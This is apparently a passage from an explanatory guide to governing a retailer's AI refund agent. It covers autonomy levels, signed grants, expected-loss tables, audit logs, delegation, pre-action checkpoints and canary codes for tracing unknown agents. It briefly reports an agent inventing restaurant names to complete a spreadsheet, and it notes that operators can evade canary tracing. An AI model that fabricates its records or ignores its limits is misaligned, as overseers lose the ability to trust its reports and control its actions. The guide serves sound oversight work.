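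With a £50 limit, the refund agent would work at level 4 for large refunds and close to level 5 for small ones. Feng and colleagues might object to level 5, since they think its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They suggest it could be justified if human involvement makes the results worse, or if the agent works in a closed environment where its mistakes cannot affect the outside world. Refunds meet neither condition, because a clerk might well improve the agent's decisions and its mistakes would lose real money. The retailer's only reason to leave small refunds unchecked is that checking them might cost more than it saves.

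The levels also fit this agent awkwardly because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, who here is the customer. A customer who approves her own refund provides no oversight, so the retailer has to treat its clerks as the users when it applies the levels.

Some later work, such as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), uses the same scale. ARC applies it to agents that companies build themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels. Other scales use similar numbers for different things. In *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026), a level 3 agent carries out reversible or low-risk actions within a policy and a budget, and level 4 requires the company to accept the risk explicitly. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent at level A3 can take consequential actions alone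 within limits, and one at A4 can also pass some of its authority to others. A grant should describe the permitted actions in words, because one engineer could think "level 3" means the agent must ask the clerk, while another thinks it can pay the customer.

#### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. An outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, would issue them. The developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which presents evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The body would then run its own private tests and certify the agent if it passed. Each certificate would apply to a particular model, set of tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it when any of these changed.

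To measure an agent's level of autonomy, Feng and colleagues suggest that testers first have it attempt a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, the testers repeat the tasks with increasing human involvement until it succeeds. This method partly measures competence, which they want to keep separate from autonomy. For example, a refund agent that worked unsupervised and never asked anyone for help, but often paid the wrong people, could fail the unaided round and miss level 5.

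A certificate could help the retailer compare products, but the retailer would still have to decide how much of its own money to risk. The difference between two levels can also be small in practice. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if the user can let it proceed with a simple approval.

### How three companies set limits

IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, MSD and OCBC decided what their agents may do. These are the companies' own accounts, and none reports how often the agents made mistakes.

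Dayos, which sells automation software, replaced its internal IT helpdesk system with an agent built on its own product. The company first scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before the agent applies it. The agent may not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software.

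Dayos says the change took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year. In the automated group, the employee who made the request confirms the agent's solution, and a reviewer audits a selection of cases biweekly. The employee can tell whether a new password works, but is a poor judge of whether she should have access to a confidential folder. Dayos puts access requests in this group because it considers them fully reversible. It can remove the access later, but she may already have copied the files.

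The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, assigns each agent as a whole to one of five levels of agency, based on what it can do, what data it uses and how closely people oversee it. Lower-level agents go through a light review, mid-level agents need an AI impact assessment, and higher-level agents go to the company's technology architects and, where appropriate, are also tested. MSD will not enable the highest levels until it has software that enforces its policies while the agents run. By default, it also restricts agents that come with purchased software to working within that software, because the vendor may not have tested them elsewhere.

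OCBC, a Singapore bank, limits its agents by type of task. Its private banking subsidiary uses agents to read customers' tax returns, company reports and property documents, and to draft a memo on where their wealth came from. The agents cannot start work on their own or decide whether to accept a customer. Employees check the figures partway through and approve the final memo. This keeps the decision with a person, but an employee who reads only the draft may miss something the agent left out.

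Dayos's approach suits the retailer best because it lets one agent have different amounts of autonomy for different requests. MSD's levels would give the refund agent a single rating, although a £15 refund and a £600 refund carry very different risks. OCBC's rule would require a clerk to decide all 1,000 daily requests.

### What a £50 limit costs

Suppose the 900 daily requests for less than £50 average £20, the other 100 average £300, and the agent gets 2% of each group wrong. For simplicity, assume that every mistake is a refund the agent should have refused, and that the retailer never gets the money back. A clerk needs five minutes to review a request.

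| | Under £50 | £50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 900 | 100 |
| Average refund | £20 | £300 |
| Wrong refunds a day | 18 | 2 |
| Expected loss a day | £360 | £600 |
| Time to review them all | 75 hours | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Expected loss per hour of review | £4.80 | £72 |

The large requests are a tenth of the total but account for over 60% of the expected loss of £960 a day. If a clerk costs £18 an hour, reviewing them costs £150 a day and could save up to £600. Reviewing the small ones as well would bring the total review time to about 83 hours a day and cost a further £1,350 to save at most £360.

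By signing a £50 limit, Marsh accepts an expected loss of £360 a day, or about £131,000 a year. She should sign alone only if the retailer allows her to write off that much. A manager with authority to approve any single £20 refund may not have authority to approve 900 of them a day. The true loss will be higher, because clerks will miss some of the wrong refunds among the large requests.

The calculation leaves out wrong refusals, which save the retailer money at the customer's expense. If Marsh looked only at the retailer's losses, an agent that refused too many valid claims would seem to be doing well. Customers need an easy way to have a clerk reconsider a refusal, and Marsh should count how often clerks reverse the agent's decision.

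#### When the mistakes have a common cause

If the mistakes are independent, the daily loss stays fairly steady. On about 19 days in 20, the agent would wrongly pay 10 to 26 small refunds, for a loss of roughly £200 to £520. But an agent applies the same model and instructions to every request, so one misunderstanding can affect many of them at once.

In an extreme case, the agent might make no mistakes for 49 days and then pay all 900 small requests wrongly on the fiftieth. The average loss would still be £360 a day, but the retailer would lose £18,000 in one day. Marsh cannot tell from the average alone which kind of risk she is accepting.

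A more realistic fault might affect one type of product. Suppose footwear makes up a tenth of small requests, and a change to the agent's instructions leads it to accept worn shoes as unused. If all of these refunds are wrong, the retailer loses an extra £1,800 a day. That comes to £25,200 if it notices after two weeks, and half that if it notices after one. The cost depends heavily on how quickly someone finds the fault, but the expected-loss calculation does not include this delay.

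A clerk who checks 20 small refunds each weekday, after the agent has paid them, would need 100 minutes a day. She would find about two wrong refunds among the 100 she checks in a normal week, and about twelve in a week with the footwear fault. The clerks who review large refunds might notice the fault sooner if it also affects expensive shoes.

If customers learn that nobody checks claims below £50, some will submit more of them or split a large claim into several small ones. The true error rate would then be higher than the 2% found in the trial, and the average small refund could approach £50. A limit on each refund does not prevent this, so the grant also needs limits on the daily total and on repeat claims by the same customer.

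#### The signed grant

Marsh's grant for the refund agent could look like this:

| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Customer refund agent, AI-014 |
| May do alone | Pay or refuse refunds under £50 |
| Needs a clerk's approval | Any refund of £50 or more, and a customer's third refund in 30 days |
| May not do | Offer vouchers, change bank details, or make exceptions to the returns policy |
| Daily ceiling | £20,000 in refunds without approval, after which clerks take over |
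| Loss accepted | About £360 a day on average, and at most £20,000 on the worst day |
| Checks | A clerk reviews 20 small refunds each weekday and reconsiders any refusal on request |
| Suspension | Marsh suspends the grant if a week's checks find six or more wrong refunds |
| Early review | Any change to the model, instructions, tools or returns policy |
| Signed | Helen Marsh, 7 December 2026, with the finance director's countersignature |
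| Expires | 1 March 2027; after that, a clerk approves every payment unless Marsh has renewed the grant |

She can now complete the last line of the register entry, which records the risk that remains after safeguards. Software should enforce the ceiling and the £50 limit, because an agent may misread or ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

### How autonomy grows without a decision

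The retailer could sign a sensible grant in December and have a very different agent by March. BCG warns that companies tend to give successful agents more autonomy or new abilities, and that these upgrades may not trigger a full review. For example, an engineer might connect the refund agent to the delivery system to trace lost parcels. If the connection also lets the agent send replacements, it can give away goods as well as money.

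A new model can change the risk even when the permissions stay the same. The £50 limit still applies, but Marsh based it on the old model's 2% error rate. The new model may be better on average and still misapply a rule that the old one applied correctly.

Holmström describes how the design of a screen can also shift authority. In his example, an agent drafts replies to questions about bills, and an employee checks and sends them. Then the company adds a button that sends a draft with one click, and sets targets for replies per hour. The employee is still formally in charge, but accepting the draft is now by far the easiest option.

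A manager who watches a colleague build an agent could easily overestimate how much control people will have once it is running. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the five levels to 30 agent products, using public information. On business platforms, the person who builds an agent often works at level 1 or 2, choosing each trigger and action. But the finished agent may run at levels 3 to 5 whenever an email arrives or a record changes, with nobody involved. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so actual settings in companies may be stricter.

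#### What usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had completed around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users stop approving each step as they gain experience and instead watch for problems. That is plausible, but people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it, so those who reached 750 sessions were probably more trusting than average from the start.

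Agents' longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling back somewhat. They lengthened steadily, without jumping when Anthropic released new models. A typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds, so the growth was among a small group of heavy users. A company that waited for a model upgrade to review how much its agents may do alone would have missed this growth.

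Later figures suggest that many programmers also grant permission permanently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But a rule that lets commands run without asking in effect grants the agent autonomy, with no expiry date and perhaps no record outside the programmer's own settings.

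The vendor can also change an agent's level of autonomy. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check, rather than the user, decides whether most actions go ahead. Enterprise customers initially had to opt in, and administrators can set a different default or turn the mode off. Anthropic published the usage figures to explain this change, and presents it as safer than manual approval. Even if it is, Anthropic would have increased the autonomy of agents at any company on a team plan that had never chosen a default.

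Programmers' habits may not carry over to refunds, because a programmer usually sees the result of her agent's work and can often restore an earlier version of the code, whereas Marsh may never see a wrong refund. Marsh's clerks will still face similar pressure to approve faster, and if the agent performs well for a month, someone will probably suggest raising the limit to £100. That may be a good idea, but it needs a new calculation and signature.

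### Renewing and withdrawing a grant

An expiry date makes the company review the grant even if nothing obvious has changed. Marsh's grant returns the agent to human approval on 1 March, so if everyone forgot the review, a backlog would build up and somebody would soon notice. If the grant continued by default, nobody would have a reason to look.

But reviewing everything takes 83 hours a day, about 11 clerks' full shifts. To avoid this, Marsh may renew the grant without reading it. The retailer can guard against that by requiring new evidence for each renewal, such as the results of the weekly checks, the number of refusals that clerks reversed, and a list of changes to the agent since she last signed.

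Some changes should prompt an earlier review. IMDA suggests that companies define these triggers in advance, including model updates, changes to tools, odd behaviour, and new legal requirements. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to the agent's instructions, and a full review only for changes such as a new model or more autonomy. Holmström is stricter and lists any change of instructions as a reason to reapprove the agent's authority.

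For a refund agent, Holmström is closer to the truth. Adding "be generous to loyal customers" to its instructions takes a minute and could cost more than a new model. But it would be absurd to do a full review every time someone corrects a spelling mistake. The retailer could run each new version on a few hundred old requests and send it to Marsh only if the decisions differ by more than an agreed amount.

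Withdrawing autonomy should be quicker than granting it. Holmström would let either the workflow's owner or a risk or compliance reviewer suspend an agent's authority, so that the person who benefits from the agent is not the only one who can stop it. At the retailer, a compliance officer could suspend the agent's authority if Marsh was slow to act because she had promised her director savings.

She does not always have to withdraw all of it. If the checks reveal the footwear fault, she can send footwear requests to clerks and let the agent keep handling the rest. If nobody knows the cause, she can hold all small payments for a day while the engineers investigate. Customers would wait a little longer, but the retailer would not need 11 clerks at an hour's notice.

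These options depend on the product. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index. They found none for four agents that could act autonomously, including IBM's watsonx and HubSpot's Breeze. Some business platforms only let the customer stop every agent at once or take down the whole deployment. Before she signs, Marsh should ask what the product allows, because the authority she grants will be harder to withdraw if she can't withdraw only part of it.

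### Whether formal grants slow adoption

A manager who wants to try an agent may reasonably complain that contracts, signatures and expiry dates will cost more than the mistakes they prevent. A large company with thousands of agents could spend all its time on grants of authority, and the signers would soon stop reading them. Staff might also build agents without telling anyone, which would leave the company with less control than before.

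Holmström replies that most uses of AI do not need a contract. An employee who asks a chatbot to edit a memo and then checks the result has given the chatbot no authority. He would require a contract only where the AI's output can become a company action without much human rework, and would add testing for irreversible financial or legal actions. MSD's light review for the lower levels follows similar reasoning. A company can also sign one standing grant for a class of agents, such as those that only read documents and write drafts, so that employees can start using a new one the same day.

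Some evidence suggests that most agent actions are low-risk. Anthropic analysed nearly a million actions that agents took through its models and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. But it relied on its own AI to classify them, and nearly half were in software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which many agents that handle refunds would do in every case.

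GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, started early with narrow permissions. In October 2025 it gave its own staff two coding agents for use on lower-risk systems, without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built the logging and controls for a wider release to other agencies and eventually to contractors. Its developers could use the agents before the agency had solved every problem, and each expansion was a separate decision.

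Neither MSD nor GovTech reports how long its approvals take, so it is unclear how much delay a well-designed process causes. A quick route also gives people a reason to describe an agent as low-risk, and the person filling in the form is often the one who wants the agent. The refund agent's £20 payments, for example, look trivial one at a time, but its mistakes cost £131,000 a year. The retailer could let any team use an agent that drafts replies under a standing grant, but require an individual signature for any agent that can send money.

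## Tracing an agent's action back to a person

The refund agent now has an owner and a signed grant, but these are of little use if the retailer cannot tell which payments the agent made. Suppose a director notices a doubtful refund of £38 in the bank records. To trace it to Helen Marsh, the director has to find out which agent sent the money, what permission it used, and who granted that permission.

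### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

The quickest way to connect an agent to a payment system is to give it an existing login. If an engineer lets the refund agent use the account "refunds-team", which six clerks also use, the payment record will show the account, the time and the amount, but not who sent the refund. The director can guess that a refund sent at three in the morning came from the agent, but one sent at two in the afternoon could have come from the agent or any of the six clerks.

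Letting the agent use a clerk's personal login is worse, because the record then identifies the wrong person. Hundreds of refunds a day appear in the clerk's name, and she has to prove she did not make the bad ones. If she is dishonest, she can hide a refund to a friend among them and blame the agent. The agent can also do everything she is allowed to do, including things it doesn't need for refunds, and the retailer cannot cut off the agent without locking her out too.

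Consumers have the same problem with their own agents. On 19 November, Chia Der Jiun, head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, warned consumers not to give agents the login details for their financial accounts because the safeguards are still too weak (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). But people may have no other way to let an agent pay a bill. Chia also said that many financial institutions had yet to set terms or channels for agents to use their services (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol to help institutions determine an agent's identity, authority and mandate.

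A company that forbids borrowed logins should also make it quick to get an account for an agent. If a new account takes three weeks and getting a colleague's password takes a minute, some engineers will use the password.

### Building the trail

The first step is to give the agent its own identity. IMDA recommends a unique identity that the agent can prove cryptographically. In practice, the agent's software signs requests with a secret key, and the payment system checks each signature against a matching public key. Because only someone with the secret key can produce the signature, it is better evidence of identity than the agent's name, which anyone can copy into a message.

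The company then links this identity to whoever is accountable for it. IMDA would accept a human user, a department or a supervising agent, but somebody still has to answer for a supervising agent. The retailer should link the identity to Marsh, the owner named in its register, rather than to her department. IMDA also advises companies to issue all agent identities from one central system, so that they can spot agents that behave oddly and remove unneeded identities.

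The record should also show in what capacity the agent acts. When the refund agent pays £20 overnight, it acts under Marsh's grant and nobody else is involved. When a clerk asks it to prepare a £300 refund, it acts for the clerk, who then approves the payment. If the record lists both payments only under "refund agent", Marsh may have to explain a decision that the clerk made.

#### Permissions that expire

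An agent's permissions should normally be narrow, end after a set time or session, and not be transferable. IMDA adds a rule of thumb that people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a clerk who is not allowed to see staff salaries should not be able to get them by asking an agent.

At the retailer, this rule separates the person who creates the agent's credential from the person who gives it authority. Owen Price's engineers can connect the agent to the payment system, but they can't authorise it to approve refunds unless they have the authority to approve refunds themselves. Marsh has that authority, so the permission has to come from her.

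The rule sets only a maximum. Marsh can also change the returns policy and read her team's personnel files, but the agent needs neither power. The rule is easier to apply to types of action than to quantities, because an agent can use a permission far more often than the person who granted it would.

IMDA acknowledges that today's authorisation systems fit agents poorly. These systems usually fix permissions in advance, but an agent may need different ones as its task changes. An engineer who cannot predict what the agent will need may be tempted to grant every permission, so the company needs a quick way for the agent to request an extra one.

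#### A log that names the authorisation

The last step is to record each action with the permission that allowed it. An entry that reads "AI-014 paid £38" identifies the agent. If it also includes the number of Marsh's grant, the director can find out who allowed the payment and whether the grant was still in force.

The payment system should write this entry, because an agent's own account of its work may be wrong. The agent that invented restaurant names to complete an expenses spreadsheet could presumably have invented a log too. According to IMDA, Dayos's helpdesk agent produces a chain of reasoning and a confidence score for every action it handles alone. A reviewer can use that reasoning to see where a decision may have gone wrong, but it comes from the same model that made the decision. The retailer should therefore also keep a record of what the agent read and which tools it used.

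#### Buying an identity system

Companies do not have to build all this themselves. IMDA says vendors are extending identity systems for staff to cover agents, and cites Microsoft Entra Agent ID and Alibaba Cloud's Agent ID Guard as examples.

A buyer should ask whether the product records the business owner as well as the engineer who maintains the agent, and what happens to the agent's access when either of them leaves. Software can pass the role to the next person on a list, such as the owner's manager, but that person still has to accept it.

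### Ownership and delegation in formal terms

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) defines the links between people and agents mathematically. Ownership is a relation between a person and an agent, so if Alice owns a trading agent called AgentX, the pair (Alice, AgentX) belongs to the set Own.

Delegation gives the agent a right to act for a limited time. Each delegation is a list of five items, namely the person, the agent, the permission, the start time and the end time. Alice lets AgentX trade up to $50,000 between times t₁ and t₂, so the set Del contains:

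(Alice, AgentX, trade up to $50,000, t₁, t₂)

AgentX then has Alice's authority for a trade at time t only if all four of these conditions hold:

- the pair (Alice, AgentX) is in Own
- Del contains a delegation from Alice to AgentX for that kind of trade
- t falls between the start and end of the delegation
- Alice has not revoked it.

In the same notation, Marsh's grant would be (Marsh, AI-014, pay refunds under £50, 7 December 2026, 1 March 2027). A refund on 2 March would fail the third condition.

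The definition omits some things that a company needs. None of the four conditions covers whether Alice herself may trade $50,000, so a company would have to add IMDA's rule as a fifth. The test also applies to each action separately, so an agent could make many trades of $49,000 and each would pass. To enforce the retailer's daily ceiling of £20,000, the software has to keep a separate running total.

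#### Revoking permission in time

Revocation can also come too late. In a longer example, Ramil and colleagues give AgentX a 30-day delegation and delay every trade above $10,000 by about 13 minutes. Halfway through the month, the agent's response time rises from its usual 200 milliseconds to 280, a possible sign of tampering. Alice revokes the delegation one minute after the agent submits a $50,000 trade. The revocation takes about four minutes to become final on the network, so it blocks the trade. If she had waited ten minutes, the trade might have gone through first.

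The retailer could use this idea. If the payment system held each small refund for two hours, Marsh could cancel any still pending when a clerk found a fault, and few customers would notice the delay.

#### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the signer controlled the secret key for a particular identity. A rival agent therefore cannot impersonate AgentX without stealing AgentX's key. If the delegation is signed with Alice's key, she will find it hard to deny later that she approved it, although she could still say that someone stole her key.

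The signature does not prove which model the agent was running. Someone could replace the model with a cheaper or malicious one and leave the key in place. Ramil and colleagues therefore add a fingerprint of the approved model and compare the agent's behaviour with that model's normal behaviour. They concede that this comparison is statistical. It can raise false alarms when the network is slow and miss a replacement that behaves almost like the original.

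A signature also doesn't show whether the decision was right, since the agent signs good and bad refunds in the same way. Ramil and colleagues write that their system can prove who is liable but cannot compel compensation beyond money the owner has already set aside. The claim to prove liability is too strong, because the signatures establish only who owned the agent and what the owner allowed it to do, and a court decides who owes compensation.

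The system is designed for open networks where nobody trusts a central administrator, so it keeps identities on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. A retailer controls its own staff directory and payment system, so it could store the same five items in an ordinary database. The paper includes proofs and a worked example but no trial in a company, so it gives no evidence about how often people would enter the wrong owner or leave an old delegation in place.

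### Checking an action before it happens

A log written after a payment helps only with investigating it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of financial firms have proposed a framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), that checks and records an agent's actions before the agent takes them. MAS published it on 3 July 2026. Fintech News Singapore says it is aimed at agents that can act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit.

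SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. As the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains, no action should go ahead until the agent has declared it and the system has authorised and assessed it. The refund agent would first have to declare the £38 payment and the customer it was for. The checkpoint would compare this with Marsh's grant, and could let the payment through or call for human review. The firm would keep a record to support review, accountability and correction if nobody had intended the result.

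The checkpoint records proposals as well as completed actions, so it can reveal problems that a payment log would miss. If the refund agent proposed 40 payments above its limit in one morning, Marsh would want to know, but none of them would appear in the payment log.

A checkpoint can only test what the company has turned into a rule or a measurable risk. It can easily check whether £38 is below £50, but probably not whether a customer has worn a pair of shoes, so most of the refund agent's mistakes would pass.

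Firms have tested SAFR in payments and treasury operations, wealth management, compliance reviews and work with clients, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), which gives no results. Baker McKenzie points out that the July paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, so a bank in Singapore may build its controls differently.

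### Where the chain breaks

#### Agents that call other agents

Suppose the refund agent calls a second agent to assess photographs of damaged goods, and the second agent calls a third to look up prices. This creates a delegation chain, the sequence of authorisations from Marsh to the refund agent and on to the others. If the third agent's log records only that the second one called it, an investigator has to work back through every log in between, and cannot trace the action to Marsh if an entry is missing.

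IMDA notes that current identity systems handle this case poorly because they are generally designed for a single, unique individual. The formal definition from Ramil and colleagues does not cover it either, since a delegation in their notation always starts with a person. One solution is to include the original request and the number of Marsh's grant with every call. The agent that assesses photographs should also have its own, smaller permission, because if it inherits the refund agent's, it can send money when it only needs to look at pictures.

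#### Agents that serve several people

An agent that works for many employees may have more access than any one of them. Suppose a trainee is allowed to read orders but not refund them, and she asks an agent that can issue refunds to refund one. If the agent checks only its own permissions, it will issue the refund, and she will have used it to do something she isn't authorised to do. The agent should therefore check whether the person asking is allowed to take the action, and the log should include her name.

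Tracing an action to a person is harder when several people contribute to it. A clerk might ask the agent to review a customer's account, and a supervisor might later tell it to be generous. The company could require one of them to confirm any resulting payment, or it could record both instructions and accept that the action traces back to two people.

#### Outside vendors

When a vendor runs the agent, some of the records are on the vendor's computers. The retailer may see that "the vendor's service" made a payment, but not which agent made it or what that agent had read. IMDA suggests asking for a separate identity token for each agent and for access keys that work only for stated purposes. If the vendor uses one key for all its customers' agents, the retailer again has the problem of a shared account, this time shared with other companies' agents.

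A company remains accountable even if its vendor keeps poor records. Under guidelines that MAS issued in October 2026, financial institutions remain accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). The guidelines do not apply to retailers, but a retailer's customers will also complain to it first.

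#### Missing logs

Companies delete logs to save money and protect privacy, so a complaint can arrive after the relevant logs are gone. The retailer should keep the payment entries for at least as long as customers can dispute a refund. It also needs to know how long its vendors keep their logs, because the shorter period limits how far back anyone can trace an action.

Even a complete log can be hard to use. If the payment system records bank references and the agent records order numbers, somebody has to match the records by time and amount, which is slow when the agent handles 1,000 requests a day. Giving each request a number that appears in every system avoids this, but the retailer has to introduce these numbers before the first dispute.

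### Finding the account behind an unknown agent

An investigator outside the company that runs the agent starts with much less information than one inside it. If somebody else's agent floods the retailer with false refund claims, the retailer can see the messages and the accounts that sent them, but it does not know which AI company supplies the model or who is paying for it. The AI company has that information in its logs, but cannot tell which of its sessions the retailer is complaining about.

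*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own test. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected.

One proposed solution is to plant a marker, called a canary, in something the agent is about to read. The marker can be a made-up reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, in a reply from customer support. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, notes when the agent read the code and asks the AI companies to search their logs from around that time. If the code appears in a session, the company can identify the account the session belongs to.

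Tracing an agent with a planted code works well when its operator is not trying to hide. In the tests, a simple text search found every code that the researchers had put into conversations and into the web pages of a hacking exercise. On ordinary websites, the difficulty was getting the code to the model, because software often strips a page down before the model reads it. Chocron and colleagues report that visible codes got through more than 60% of the time, even when another AI model had extracted the text.

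Exact codes are lost if software rewrites the text or transcribes a phone call. For these cases, the researchers planted combinations of features, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking, and trained software to recognise them. No single feature identifies a session, but several within a short period might. The table gives the results with five planted features when nobody tried to evade detection.

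| Setting | Features that had to match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercise | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

If 1,000 unrelated conversations took place during the search period, about 15 would falsely match, alongside the one the investigator wanted. For web pages, the number would be 106. When the researchers required all five features on web pages, the false-match rate fell to 2%, but they found only 86.3% of the marked pages. The search therefore produces a list of candidates for someone to investigate, which is also how Chocron and colleagues present it.

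The real rates may well be different. An AI model wrote the test conversations, and the hacking result is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. In two of the settings, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. Operators who deliberately alter what their agents read can also reduce the success rate, sometimes sharply, though this often makes the agents worse at their work.

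The method works only if the AI company keeps logs and cooperates, and it cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on its own computers. It also traces an agent only as far as an account. If the account belongs to the retailer, the AI company can name the retailer but not Marsh. If it belongs to a software vendor with 500 customers, the vendor has to work out which customer's agent it was. Identifying the person then depends on the records of the company that used the agent.

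### What tracing costs in privacy

A log that can connect any refund to a person also contains a lot of information about people who did nothing wrong. It may include a customer's explanation that she is returning a dress because of an illness, or show how many seconds each clerk spent on each case. A manager could use those times to rank the clerks by speed, which would give them a reason to approve refund requests without reading them.

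Removing personal details from logs afterwards is difficult. Chocron and colleagues published most of their data but withheld all the raw conversation logs from their hacking tests, because a few contained personal information that they could not remove without distorting the data. A retailer's logs would contain far more about real people than these, which came from a controlled experiment.

The benefits and drawbacks of logging depend on what the company records. Signing grants is part of Marsh's job, so a record that she signed one reveals almost nothing private. A record of every question an employee asks a general-purpose assistant could reveal a health problem or a plan to resign, and most of those questions lead to no action that anyone would need to trace. The retailer should therefore log every payment and every change to a customer's record, but much less of what people ask.

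An organisation can also keep the audit trail separate from the content of requests. The payment log needs the request number, the agent, the grant, the amount and the time. The customer's message can stay in the customer service system, where fewer people can read it and it has its own deletion date. An investigator with a good reason can look up the message, and the system can record that she did.

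Both identity papers limit disclosure. In Ramil and colleagues' proposed system, an agent can show an auditor its identifier and its owner without revealing how it works or performs. Chocron and colleagues keep the search inside the AI company, so the requesting body does not see unrelated sessions and operators do not have to identify themselves all the time. They would restrict requests to authorised bodies, have each request recorded, and have the AI company review a match before anyone acts on it. These safeguards matter because the same method could expose someone who runs an agent anonymously for a good reason, such as a journalist.

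A blockchain is less suitable for employees. Ramil and colleagues keep sensitive personal information off it, but the link between an owner's identifier and her agent stays on it permanently. This permanent record helps if she later denies owning the agent, but it is harder to justify for an employee who looked after an agent for three months and then changed jobs.

Employees also benefit from a good audit trail. If the agent and the six clerks share an account, any of the clerks could be suspected of issuing a refund that the agent paid. With separate identities, the log shows that the agent paid it, which clears all six. The retailer is more likely to keep their trust if it tells them what it records and does not use the log to measure their speed.

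### One wrong refund in five log entries

On 16 December, the refund agent pays a customer £38 for a pair of shoes that she has already worn. The retailer's systems contain these entries, all invented:

| Entry | Time | Where | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 December, 09:40 | Register of grants | Helen Marsh signs grant G-31, which lets AI-014 pay refunds under £50 until 1 March 2027; the finance director countersigns |
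| 2 | 7 December, 11:15 | Identity system | Owen Price's team issues a credential to AI-014 under G-31, with the same expiry date |
| 3 | 16 December, 14:02:10 | Tool log | AI-014, acting under its own grant and not for a clerk, opens request 58213 and reads the message and the order |
| 4 | 16 December, 14:02:31 | Checkpoint | AI-014 proposes to refund £38; the amount, the daily total and the customer's earlier claims are within G-31; allowed |
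| 5 | 16 December, 14:02:33 | Payment system | £38 paid for request 58213, using AI-014's credential under G-31 |

The director starts with the payment and works backwards. The fifth entry identifies the agent, the request and the grant. The fourth confirms that the payment was within the limits, and the third shows that no clerk was involved. The second names the team that issued the credential, and the first shows that Marsh authorised the agent to make payments like this one. With the shared account, she would have had seven suspects and no grant to look up.

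The director still does not know who, if anyone, is to blame. Marsh may have left the word "unused" in the returns policy too vague. Price's team may have summarised the policy badly in the agent's instructions. The model may have misread a clear rule, or the customer may have lied about the shoes. The five entries would look the same in every case. The director can narrow down the causes by reading the customer's message and the instructions, but she then has to judge whether somebody should have done better.

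Marsh expected about 18 wrong small refunds a day when she signed the grant, and the finance director agreed to the loss. One wrong refund for a pair of worn shoes therefore doesn't show that she was careless. But if that week's checks had already found eight wrong refunds and she had let the agent carry on, she would have ignored her own limit of six, and the director could reasonably blame her for the ninth.

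## Human approval and how well reviewers check

Under Marsh's grant, a clerk must approve every refund of £50 or more before the agent can pay it. This is an approval checkpoint, a point at which an agent must stop until a person approves its next action. The retailer hopes the checkpoint will save up to £600 a day in wrong refunds, but it will save the full £600 only if the clerks notice every one.

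### How an approval checkpoint works

When the agent proposes a refund of £285, the payment system holds the money and adds a request to a clerk's queue.

IMDA suggests that companies require human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as deleting records, sending messages or making payments. It also suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as when an agent opens a database outside its work or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own limits, such as a maximum price for anything an agent buys for them.

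Marsh's grant has one approval trigger for high stakes (£50) and one for unusual behaviour (a customer's third refund in 30 days). But every refund is a payment, so IMDA's list would also require approval for the small ones, which Marsh exempted because of the cost of checking them.

IMDA advises companies to keep each request short and clear, without long logs or raw data, but to include the risk and perhaps a confidence score. The clerk's screen might look like this:

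| On the screen | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Refund £285 to the customer's card |
| Agent's reason | Coat arrived with a torn lining; returned on day 12 |
| Rule | Faulty goods, within 30 days |
| Evidence | Order, customer's message, two photographs, warehouse scan |
| Anything unusual | Customer's third refund in 30 days |
| If this is wrong | The money arrives the same day, and the retailer would have to ask for it back |

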